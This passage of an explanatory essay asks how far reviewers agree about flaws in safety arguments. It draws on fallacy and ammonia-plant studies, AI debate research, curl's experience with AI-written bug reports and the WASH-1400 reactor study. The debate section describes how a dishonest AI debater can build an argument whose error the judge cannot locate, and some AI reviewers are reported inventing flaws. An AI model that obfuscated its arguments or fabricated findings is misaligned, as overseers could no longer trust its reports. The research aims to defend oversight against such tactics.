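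Reproducing a model's results does not settle whether its conclusions are sound. Another Imperial model estimated how much lockdowns and other measures had slowed the virus in Europe. Eglen (2020), in *CODECHECK certificate 2020-011*, reran it in June and found the reproduction straightforward. Swedish researchers then argued in *Nature* that the model had fundamental shortcomings and could not support its published conclusions, according to Lund University's *Model used to evaluate lockdowns was flawed*. Eglen's result holds whether or not they were right.

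Researchers were eventually able to test one of CovidSim's main assumptions against the course of the epidemic. The model needs a starting value for R0, the number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune. In *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9*, a team at Edinburgh first got the same results as Imperial from the same inputs, then found that the program would have forecast the epidemic well with a higher initial R0. They could discover this only by comparing the forecasts with what happened later, but the government had to decide in March 2020.

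## How far do competent reviewers agree about flaws in a safety argument?

The arguments over *Growth in a Time of Debt* and CovidSim lasted so long partly because no calculation could settle them, which left readers relying on expert judgment. That would matter less if experts agreed. If ten engineers read a safety case separately and all objected to the same paragraph, most people would take the objection seriously without a test. Hardly anyone has measured whether reviewers agree like this, and the most direct evidence comes from two people who read three documents.

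### Two readers and three safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined how often safety arguments contain faulty reasoning. Two of the four researchers separately read three industrial safety cases, highlighted every passage that seemed faulty and noted why. They then compared their findings and agreed on a joint list.

One argument was that aircraft over Europe could safely fly with less vertical distance between them. Another was that a clay formation in Switzerland was stable enough to hold radioactive waste for at least ten million years. The last, which was preliminary, was that Europe's airspace would stay safe under a single traffic organisation.

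| Safety case | Flaws found by A | Flaws found by B | Found by both | Distinct flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The waste case has only two distinct flaws because the reviewers later decided that one of A's three objections was mistaken. That leaves 45 flaws across the three cases, only eight of which both reviewers had spotted.

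The reviewers agreed even less than the four shared findings in the aircraft-separation case suggest. All four are in a category called "using the wrong reasons", meaning that the evidence doesn't bear on the claim. For example, one claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but three of the four supporting statements were only that parts of the training had been specified. The category has 16 entries, but 15 of them are the same bad inference, repeated in different parts of the argument. Reviewer B marked it every time, while A marked the first few instances and ignored the rest. If the repeated inference counts as one flaw, the reviewers found 15 different flaws between them and shared only one. Outside this category, A found ten flaws and B found three, with none in common. Each reviewer flagged two passages as ambiguous, with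 no overlap.

They did better on the airspace case. Both noticed that its arguments left out interactions between regions, such as a controller handing an aircraft to a colleague in the next region. The airspace as a whole could therefore be unsafe even if every region followed its own rules.

The reviewers seem to have missed flaws more than they disagreed about them. After talking, they dropped only one entry from their tallies, so each apparently accepted nearly everything the other had found. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, also concludes from these results that each reviewer missed flaws the other had flagged, but adds that nobody should expect perfect agreement, because one bad step can fit the definitions of several fallacies. In some cases, then, the reviewers may have given the same problem different names.

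This study is small and provides only limited evidence. Greenwell and colleagues used two reviewers to get a fuller list of flaws, not to measure agreement. Only the two people who had reported the flaws confirmed them, and they were writing a paper together. They had picked cases that people without expert knowledge of aviation or geology could follow, and they judged only the reasoning, not whether the aircraft or the waste would be safe. Specialists might have agreed more, or they might have found more to disagree about.

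### Seven analyses of one ammonia plant

Most safety arguments rest on estimates, such as how often a pipe breaks or how far a gas cloud spreads. A European project called ASSURANCE tested how well specialists agree on such estimates. Between 1998 and 2001, seven teams, including Britain's Health and Safety Executive and the Dutch research organisation TNO, analysed the same ammonia storage plant. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that the teams had the same documents, could visit the site together, and received the answers to each other's questions.

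All seven teams identified the most important hazards, but the six that estimated the frequencies of a common set of 11 accidents gave very different numbers. For a break in the connection between a delivery truck and the arm that unloads it, the estimates ranged from about once in 270 years to about once in 7 million years.

Part of the spread came from an unclear question. For a break in one ten-inch pipe, the highest estimate was 20,000 times the lowest. The teams had assumed pipe lengths from 10 to 900 metres, and one team assumed the pipe was in use for 8,000 hours a year while another assumed 20 hours. When they all assumed 10 metres and 8,000 hours, the highest estimate was about six times the lowest.

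Adopting common assumptions didn't always bring the teams' estimates much closer together. Afterward, the highest and lowest estimates were within a factor of 100 for seven of the 11 accidents, but for the truck connection the factor was still 14,000. One team had split that accident into four possible causes and could find failure data for only one. It guessed the other three, and its estimate depended mostly on those guesses. Without that team's estimate, the factor falls to 40. For a burst truck tank, the gap grew from a factor of about 150 to about 3,100.

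The teams also disagreed about consequences. One team estimated that, in unfavourable weather, the area where a burst pressurised tank could kill at least 1% of the people exposed would extend 570 metres from the tank. Another team estimated 3,800 metres.

Experiments can narrow some of these gaps. In the exercise *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion* (2021 to 2024), 21 teams compared their models of how ammonia spreads with concentrations measured in earlier field trials. But there is no similar way to check an estimate that a tank will burst once in a million years.

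Despite all this, the six teams largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely. They also agreed that the plant was too dangerous by the Dutch standard. For accidents expected once in 100,000 years, that standard allows about 10 people to be affected, and the teams' figures ranged from 20 to 2,000. The organisers had invented a dense population near the plant to make differences easier to see. This also put the risk well over the limit, so the teams could reach the same verdict even though their figures differed a hundredfold.

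A published safety case is normally one team's analysis, so a reader has little chance of noticing how much teams disagree. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which each team's stated error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' results.

### Many analysts, one dataset

Researchers can get different answers even when they all have the same data, so missing data about rare accidents may not be the only reason the ammonia results differed. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89, meaning slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players, to 2.93, meaning nearly three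 times the odds.

In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine yes-or-no hypotheses to test. No two teams analysed the scans identically, and on average a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority on each hypothesis. Results varied even more in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, in which Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. About 25% of the teams' statistical models showed a significant reduction, 17% showed a significant increase, and the rest showed neither.

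Incompetence doesn't seem to explain much of this disagreement. In the red-card study, neither the analysts' expertise nor other analysts' ratings of their work accounted for the differences in their results. Breznau and colleagues coded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but more than 95% of the variation in the teams' numerical results remained unexplained.

These teams were doing their own analyses, though, while a reviewer judges someone else's. Reviewers might agree more than analysts do, since they can accept a choice as reasonable even if they would have made a different one. The studies do show that a reviewer who would have reached a different answer hasn't necessarily found a mistake.

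### Why reviewers differ

Some disagreements are about what words mean. In the ammonia exercise, the teams had to analyse a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank. Some took this to mean that the entire contents escaped into the air at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held the liquid, and one team assumed that 40% of the roof broke. The teams were therefore calculating the consequences of different accidents. Lauridsen and colleagues warn that experts also attach different meanings to labels such as "likely event". This is a reason for caution about verdicts like the "very low" in Anthropic's risk reports.

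Translating an argument into formal logic doesn't remove this problem. Graydon gives the example of a fictional Desert Bank. Given that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, a computer can prove that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The logic is valid, but the premises use "bank" in two different senses. Greenwell and colleagues found seven kinds of flaw in their three cases, and according to Graydon none is purely formal, the kind a proof checker can reliably catch.

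Reviewers also bring different knowledge and habits. Greenwell and colleagues suggest that A found a wider variety of flaws because A had more experience with logic and argumentation. In the ammonia exercise, the teams used different databases of equipment failures, and sometimes took different numbers from the same database. The seventh team counted how many independent things had to go wrong before each accident could happen, instead of calculating frequencies, and so ranked the accidents very differently from the others. Its method ignored how likely each of those things was, so it rated three weak safeguards above two strong ones.

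Reviewers also disagree because nobody has a complete list of hazards to check a safety case against. Some of the ammonia teams looked for hazards by working back from an accident to its causes, others by asking what would happen if each device failed, and others by going through checklists. The teams still agreed on the main hazards, but an ammonia store is a familiar kind of plant, and reviewers may agree less about an unfamiliar one.

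The case for burying radioactive waste in Switzerland was based on much less experience. It described how a panel had chosen the scenarios and stated that the choice "remains a matter of expert judgment." Greenwell and colleagues thought it should also have listed the scenarios the panel rejected, with reasons. They also questioned its assumption that anyone who disturbs the site in future will have roughly today's technology, though they admitted that it is hard to see how to avoid making it. Reviewer B found nothing wrong with the same pages. Reviewers can't find an omission by looking for a faulty sentence, so they have to think of what should be there.

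### Looking for evidence of safety

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Chris Hobbs, a safety engineer at the software company BlackBerry QNX, demonstrates it with a game described in Embedded's *Paint the Iceberg Yellow*. Hobbs shows people the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and asks them to work out the rule by proposing further numbers. The rule is only that each number must be larger than the one before, but people usually try 12, 14 and 16, learn that all three fit, and announce that the rule is even numbers. They discover the real rule only when somebody tries a number they expect to fail.

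Someone writing a safety case may make the same mistake. Engineers often draw the tree of claims in Goal Structuring Notation. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) described an experiment on whether the notation influences the structure of the argument. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) cited that experiment as "some evidence" that the notation leads to confirmation bias, because engineers who use it set out to find an argument that the system is safe.

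The same paper describes how QNX tried the opposite. Between 2010 and 2016 the company prepared six safety cases for successive versions of its operating system, and all of them satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 version it asked its engineers to list every reason they could think of to doubt that the system was safe. This revealed more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. One involved an automatic check that programmers had to run whenever they submitted code for review. They said yes when asked whether they followed this rule, but when asked whether they could think of any occasion when they hadn't, some said that they didn't always repeat the check after revising the code, and that this had bothered them for some time.

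This is a company's account of its own practice, with no comparison group. Another thorough review of the product might have found some of the same problems without the new question, but six rounds of professional preparation and auditing had not found them. A member of the public with only the published safety case could not have asked the programmers.

On a mailing list for safety engineers, White (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, agreed that people who write safety cases set out to argue that the system is safe, but doubted that this amounts to bias, since they can claim only what the evidence supports. A contributor to the same discussion questioned whether anyone can identify confirmation bias without assuming something about what is true. In Hobbs's game the organiser knows the rule, but when two reviewers disagree about a safety case, often nobody knows the right answer,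 and each can accuse the other of bias.

### Putting a number on confidence

To make these judgments more systematic, researchers have proposed many methods in which a reviewer scores each piece of evidence and a formula combines the scores into an overall level of confidence. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of them. For nine, they found examples in which the method gave an implausible answer, mostly by adapting examples that its inventors had published. They couldn't test the other three this way, because two had no reproducible worked example and the third's example wasn't suitable for adapting.

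In one example, Graydon and Holloway consider an argument that a system is safe because its engineers have dealt with 21 hazards. The method gives the safety claim a score of 0.80 out of 1 if there is good evidence that each hazard has been dealt with. When they supposed that the evidence for one hazard was very poor, the score fell only to 0.77, so the good evidence about the other hazards hid a serious problem.

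Next they combined 19 of the well-supported hazards into one. This changed how the engineers' list was divided, but not the system or what anyone knew about it. The score dropped to 0.08. Two competent reviewers who agreed about every fact could get very different scores because one preferred a shorter list.

With another method, when confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. Someone almost certain that the list has gaps should not be 86% sure that the system is safe.

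The scores that go into the formulas are also inconsistent. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment by Cyra and Górski in which 31 master's students judged steps in arguments on a five-point scale, and later judged some of the same steps again. Their second answers typically differed from their first by 0.6 to 1 point, depending on the kind of step. Professionals may be more consistent than students, but Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, note that little is known about how people use these methods in practice.

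Graydon and Holloway accept that a formula may beat unaided judgment on average even if it fails in a few odd cases, but they want experiments to show it. They suggest checking first whether different people who apply a method to the same argument get similar results, because if they don't, the method isn't measuring confidence. Passing that check would not be enough, since a method whose result was always "medium" would produce perfect agreement but no information. Reviewers, too, can all agree because they share a blind spot.

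### Could the differences be useful?

Low agreement may also mean that reviewers complement each other, which is why Greenwell and colleagues used two. Reviewer A found 27 of the 45 flaws and reviewer B found 26. A was better at spotting irrelevant evidence and hasty generalisations, while B found six ambiguous passages in the airspace case and A found two.

This is a good reply for lists of flaws, provided the flaws are real. When two people find different bugs in a program, each can demonstrate their own bug and the maintainers can fix both. When two reviewers of a safety case list different flaws, somebody has to decide which entries are right and which of those matter. Greenwell's reviewers found this easy, perhaps because neither had anything to lose by accepting the other's points. When outsiders review a developer's published case, as they did Google DeepMind's in 2026, the developer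 has more reason to resist. Further reviewers may find more real flaws or raise more doubtful complaints, and counting the entries won't show which they have done.

The reply doesn't work for estimates, because a truck connection can't break both once in 270 years and once in 7 million years, whereas two objections to different paragraphs can both be right. Averaging the two figures wouldn't help much, because the result depends on the method. Averaging the failure rates gives about once in 540 years, while averaging their orders of magnitude gives about once in 40,000 years.

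## Do more reviewers help when no test settles who is right?

Suppose 200 people read the same document, and each has a 2% chance of noticing a particular error in it. Any one of them will probably miss it. But if they read independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98

where *p* is each reader's chance of finding the error and *n* is the number of readers. This is the arithmetic behind Raymond's claim about eyeballs and bugs. If there is a deciding test, 98% is also roughly the chance that everyone ends up knowing about the error, because the one reader who finds it can prove it to the rest. A published safety case often doesn't meet the conditions for this calculation.

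### When extra readers add nothing

If the flaw is in unpublished evidence, such as trials that the developer left out, *p* is zero for anyone who sees only the published material, and the formula gives zero for any number of such readers. One access reviewer, an outsider who sees non-public evidence under an agreement with the developer, is more likely to find the flaw than all of them together, even with only a 2% chance.

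Readers also differ in what they know. If only one person in a thousand knows enough to see the flaw, 200 readers picked at random will include such a person about 18% of the time. That seems closer to what happened with SIKE.

Readers may also share a mistaken assumption, such as that an attacker would use the model alone. If a shared assumption hides the flaw 30% of the time, the chance of detection with 200 readers falls from 98% to about 69%, and no number of similar readers can raise it above 70%. Adding a thousand more of them would raise it by about one percentage point, while adding fifty readers who don't share the assumption would raise it by about 20.

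### The cost of judging objections

Suppose each of the 200 reviewers raises two objections, and each objection takes three hours to judge. Judging all 400 would take 1,200 hours, or about seven months of full-time work for one person. If a five-minute test could settle each objection, the total would be about 33 hours. Merging duplicates would reduce the work, but somebody has to notice when two differently worded objections make the same point.

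The adjudicator will also make mistakes. Say 40 of the 400 objections are correct, and the adjudicator decides each one correctly 80% of the time. The adjudicator then accepts 32 of the correct objections and 72 of the incorrect ones, so more than two-thirds of the accepted objections are wrong. Adding 200 more reviewers of the same quality doubles the number of objections of each kind, but the same proportion of accepted objections is wrong.

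An objector can write in a minute that a set of trials doesn't resemble real attacks, but answering that objection takes much longer. Gohar and colleagues would move some of the work back to the objector with a standard card for each objection, or "defeater", partly to discourage frivolous challenges. The card's fields include the rationale, how serious the problem would be, and which part of the system it affects. They tried the card on two case studies but have not yet tested it with users, so it is unclear how much time it would save an adjudicator.

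### Putting it to a vote

Reviewers could avoid judging the arguments this way by voting. The best argument for voting is a theorem by the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. It applies when an odd number of people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above 50%, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001, it is right more than 99.9% of the time.

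But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, the same theorem implies that adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. The majority among 101 voters is then right about 16% of the time, and among 1,001 almost never, so a large vote can make people very confident in a wrong answer.

It is hard to know which situation the voters are in. Researchers can measure people's accuracy on questions with known answers, but a vote is needed here only because nobody can check the answer. There is also reason to fear the 45% case. If the developer has left out damaging evidence, the published argument will look better than it is, and careful readers may be especially likely to approve it.

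Voters aren't independent either, since they read the same document and often have similar training. If every pair of voters' judgments has a correlation of ρ, averaging *n* of them reduces random error only as much as averaging this many independent judgments:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With 200 judgments and a correlation of just 0.1, this comes to 200/20.9, or about ten. Even a million such judgments would be worth no more than ten independent ones. If each voter is right 55% of the time, a majority of nine independent voters is right about 62% of the time, and a majority of 201 about 92%. The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for majority votes, which also depend on how the voters' errors are linked. It covers only random error, so if all the voters are biased in the same direction, averaging won't correct the bias.

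### Errors that nobody can locate

Reviewers could try to break a disagreement down until they reach something they can check, instead of voting. AI debate is a proposal for doing this, mainly to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a human judges the argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI has written a long piece of code and another claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. The argument narrows to one step of the function, then to a library that the step uses, and finally to which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code. If debate could narrow disputes about safety cases in the same way, a test could settle disputes that no test settles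 now.

Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem with this idea in *Debate update* (2020). When they ran debates between people on physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The dishonest debater starts with a wrong answer and picks a reasonable-sounding claim that would support it, one with perhaps a 50% chance of being true, then supports that claim in the same way, and so on. After many rounds the argument probably depends on several false claims, but neither debater knows which ones they are.

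Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number more than 600 digits long. A fast test can show that it has prime factors, but finding them is extremely hard. A dishonest debater can deny that it has any by picking a number X and claiming that there are no factors below X and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one claim is false but can't say which. Dividing the range further produces thousands of claims, nearly all of them true, so spot checks will almost always favour the liar. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, because the opponent could explain to the judge why factoring is so hard. They found the physics arguments harder to tell from honest ones.

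Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. In some debate experiments, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single small claim to favour the honest side, a requirement the researchers thought was probably unreasonable. Checking a sample of the steps doesn't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, checking 50 at random will find it 5% of the time.

A reader of a safety case can be in the same position as the honest debater, even if the developer wrote the case in good faith. The reader might have good reason to doubt the conclusion, because several similar systems have failed, but be unable to point to a faulty paragraph. The rule that objections must be specific keeps out vague complaints that nobody can answer, but it also excludes this reader's well-founded doubt.

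### Making the author find the mistake

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change who has to locate the error. In their method, a prover divides its argument into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover must then choose one probability to dispute and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim, until a human judges the last one. If one claim in a hundred is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator can give each a 99% chance of being true. The prover has no reliable way to do better, so the estimator wins without finding the flaw.

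The drawback is that some correct arguments lose too. An honest prover is guaranteed a way to win only if the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts create only a small doubt about the whole. More exactly, an argument is ρ-stable (ρ here is not a correlation) if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing when each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong.

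If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. In the safety-case fragment that Barrett's team examined, seven components all had to hold, which makes ρ = 7, so a 1% doubt about each could add up to a 7% doubt about the whole. A case with hundreds of necessary components would be far less stable. This method would reject such a case even if every component were true, unless the developer could find a more stable argument for the same conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it safer to reject a sound case than to accept a flawed one, and that fits the burden of proof in a safety case.

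*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) improved on this by letting the opponent either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors or choose one of its claims to examine. Suppose an AI claims that two-thirds of the papers in a field support its conclusion, when no more than half do. It must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so checking one of the supposedly supportive papers at random exposes a lie at least a quarter of the time. Ten such checks would expose one about 94% of the time. But if the AI claims that exactly 50 papers out of 99 support it, a single misdescribed paper could reverse the majority, and the opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The new rules let the opponent win by showing how fragile the claim is.

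Their guarantee holds for each question, whereas the earlier method protects against a dishonest prover only on average. They also proved that no method can be much more efficient if it treats human judgment as a black box, using people's verdicts but nothing about how they reached them.

An earlier preprint of the prover-estimator paper defined stability using the wrong kind of probability, which led to an error in its main theorem. Three of the paper's current authors found and fixed the error. Because the argument was mathematical, others could confirm both the error and the fix.

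Both methods assume that a human can correctly answer the small questions at the end. That is reasonable when the question is which version of a library a program uses, but less so when it is whether a test network resembles the ones that attackers will face. A debate could break the second question into smaller ones about firewalls, software and staff, but somebody would still have to decide whether enough of these features match. Both methods also cannot reveal a missing trial record.

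There is little evidence yet on how well any of this works in practice. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), another theoretical paper, lists as an open problem whether debates between real language models behave as its theory predicts. Li and colleagues write that earlier experiments give some evidence that debate helps weaker models check other models' work.

### What cheap reviewers did to curl

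AI models can already serve as reviewers, though they can't yet settle who is right. Software projects have the most experience with this, and the curl project, which makes a widely used free program for transferring data, has documented its experience especially well.

During 2025, people sent curl a growing number of AI-written reports of security flaws that didn't exist. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried several remedies, according to the Linux news site LWN. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. At the start of 2026, the project stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports.

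AI was already useful to people who checked its output. In October 2025 the project finished working through 809 possible problems that two AI tools had found. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, told the project's mailing list that about 15% were real and that the developers had fixed them.

By April 2026, reports of invented flaws were no longer a problem, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). About 15% or 16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI tools became common, and many of the others described ordinary bugs. But reports were arriving twice as fast as in 2025. In May, Stenberg put the rate at more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (quoted in Willison, 2026).

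Better reports increased the curl developers' workload because the developers couldn't dismiss them. In *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*, Stenberg wrote that the reports kept him from reviewing other changes to curl. The project then refused all vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, according to an announcement partly reproduced in Feedbagel's *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*.

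On 5 November 2026 curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once from a scanning service run by Anthropic, many with code to reproduce the problem. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the developers' initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Still, 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing. The main disagreement was about whether these problems were security flaws, partly because the developers had recently raised their threshold for calling something a security flaw. Running the code can show that curl misbehaves after a strange sequence of commands, but somebody has to judge whether anyone would use that sequence. So even in software, a test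 may settle whether an objection is right without settling whether it matters.

When a flaw is serious and easy to demonstrate, the process is much quicker. In September an Anthropic researcher using the same service reported one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years and included everything needed to reproduce it. The developers confirmed it within hours.

In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg invites the public to help judge vulnerabilities in curl. Since 26 October, the project has handled its less serious ones in the open, where anyone can argue about a verdict. He hopes to share the work among more people, though he doesn't expect each report to take less of it. This also gives attackers more time to use the flaws.

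### AI objections to safety cases

The evidence on AI reviewers of safety arguments is thinner and comes from older models. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), a language model generated 171 defeaters for two industrial assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own beam. The cases' developers confirmed 25% of the defeaters as reasonable doubts or errors.

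Viger (2025) reported in slides with the same title that only about 5% of the objections were beyond repair, for example because they were irrelevant or incoherent. That leaves roughly 70% that made at least some sense but that the developers didn't confirm. The developers know these systems best, but they also wrote the arguments being challenged, and no test shows how often they were right to reject an objection.

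Viger also described a trial in which eight practitioners used the tool and added about 32% of its defeaters to their cases. About 30% of all the defeaters came only from the model and 23% only from the humans, so each found some that the other missed, as Greenwell's two reviewers did. The practitioners found the model's objections easy to review, which suggests that three hours per objection may be too high an estimate for short ones.

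Experts agreed poorly even on whether these objections were well made. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) compared two experts' scores for the 171 defeaters. The experts had scored each one from 0 to 2 on how specifically and reasonably it stated what was wrong, where, and why. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. It was lowest for the "why" part of the cruise-control defeaters, where the experts gave the same score to 42 out of 75. They gave most of those defeaters the top score, which makes a high kappa harder to achieve, but 56% agreement on a three-point scale is still poor.

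Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the scoring, using defeaters the experts had agreed about. The program agreed with individual experts more than they agreed with each other. Such a program can make scoring more consistent, but nobody has established which score it should give where the experts disagreed.

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) had four models review whole assurance cases, which can run to hundreds of pages. The models found real problems, but some of their reviews were too generic to be useful and others contained invented details, so the paper concluded that people still had to refine the reviews. The four included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, which are far behind the models of late 2026. If safety cases follow the same path as curl, newer models will write fewer bad objections and many more plausible ones, so adjudicators will have more work.

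AI could also judge who is right, and Anthropic has already had Claude review one of the company's own risk reports. Running a model 200 times costs little, but the runs share the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. If their judgments have a correlation of 0.5, 200 runs provide only about as much information as two independent opinions.

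## What happened when nuclear safety arguments were opened to the public?

In August 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated nuclear power in the US, sent out a draft of its Reactor Safety Study, better known as WASH-1400. Environmental groups, physicists, other government agencies and the power industry reviewed it, and the government collected more than 1,800 pages of comments. In January 1979 the AEC's successor announced that it no longer considered the study's overall estimate of risk reliable, although nobody had shown that the estimate was wrong.

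### How the study estimated the risk

According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at MIT, to develop the study. The accident that mattered most was a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts. No commercial reactor had ever had one, so Rasmussen's team couldn't estimate the probability from past accidents. Instead they drew event trees, which start from a fault such as a broken pipe and branch according to what works and what fails next, and fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. They then gave each step a probability, some from records of how often valves and other parts fail, often in other industries, and others from engineers' judgment.

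If an accident requires three failures, each with a probability of one in a hundred, multiplying those probabilities gives one in a million for the accident. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. A fire that burns through the cables of three safety systems can disable all of them at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

The team analysed two reactors in detail and extended the results to a hundred. The final version came out in October 1975 and was nearly a foot thick. By then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over from the AEC. Its press release put the yearly chance of a reactor accident killing someone living near a plant at one in five billion, as the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), later reminded Congress.

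### Mistakes that reviewers could prove

The American Physical Society had its own group studying reactor safety when the draft appeared. *Nuclear reactor safety* (Lewis, 1975), written by the group's chairman, describes it as a dozen physicists, chemists and engineers who worked for a year. They found no reason for "substantial short-range concern" about accidents, according to *American Physical Society Reports on Light-Water Reactor Safety* (F.A.S. Public Interest Report, 1975). The group lacked the resources to check the draft's accident probabilities independently, but it examined the long-term consequences and disagreed with the draft's team about delayed cancers, which appear years after exposure to radiation.

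Lewis told the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in January 1977 that the physicists had met Rasmussen's team face to face and resolved their major differences (*Minutes of the ACRS Reactor Safety Study Working Group Meeting*, 1977). Staff from the Department of the Interior told the same committee that they had only exchanged written comments with the team, and that they still thought it had paid too little attention to groundwater and earthquakes. Their objections may simply have been harder to settle, but the physicists clearly had better access to the team.

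Even the cancer estimates remained partly in dispute. In 1977 the NRC appointed Lewis to lead a second review, this time of the final version, with seven members who included past critics and defenders of the study. The *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) compared two theories of how radiation causes cancer. Rasmussen's team had assumed that a dose adds a fixed number of cancers. The other theory was that it multiplies the existing cancer rate, so it causes more cancers as people get older. This would raise the estimate by a factor of 1.5 if the effect lasted 30 years and 4 if it lasted for life. The reviewers, who were not biologists, declined to choose between the theories. The best evidence came from people such as uranium miners and atomic bomb survivors, most of whom were still alive, so the answer would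 take decades.

Critics had an easier target in the way the team handled common-cause failures. To stop a reactor quickly, its safety systems push control rods into the core, and the team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. They put the chance of failure for a single rod at one in 10,000. If rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred instead affects all the rods, the chance is one in a million. The team multiplied these two figures and took the square root:

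√(10^−12 × 10^−6) = 10^−9

The square root of the product of the two figures is one in a billion. Their ordinary average is about one in two million, which is 500 times higher, and nothing about reactors justified preferring the square root. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

They also said this calculation had caused more uproar than any other question of probability in the study because it was mathematical, so critics could show that it was wrong. It was no more important than the other questions. Arguments about the more subjective issues tended to end with "each side simply saying the other is wrong, but unable to prove it".

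Although the mistake could be proved, the square root was still in the final version, and NRC staff kept defending it until Lewis's group called the calculation indefensible. The mistake also mattered less than the factor of 500 suggests. NRC staff later estimated how often the whole shutdown system would fail, using one real failure in 659 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Their estimate was only four or five times as high as the study's.

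Reviewers could find another mistake using only the published numbers. In reply to worries about groundwater, the team wrote that radioactive strontium leaking into a fairly small river would stay well below the legal limit. But by the study's own figures, more than 100 curies (a unit of radioactivity) would escape each day into a river that carries about 32 billion litres a day. That is about 3 billionths of a curie per litre, or ten times the limit.

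Critics mostly looked for mistakes that made reactors seem too safe. The team had raised the probability of each category of radioactive release by 10% of the probability of its neighbouring categories, which Lewis and colleagues called "plain wrong". This slightly raised the estimated risk, and they remarked that the mistake would have caused an outcry if it had lowered the estimate.

### How uncertain was the answer?

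The team stated that its estimate of the probability of a core melt could be wrong by a factor of five. Lewis's group was sure that this range was too narrow, because the data were thin and the team hadn't carried all of its uncertainties through to the final estimate. The team also hadn't estimated the uncertainty added by extending results from two reactors to 98 others. But the group couldn't say what the right range was.

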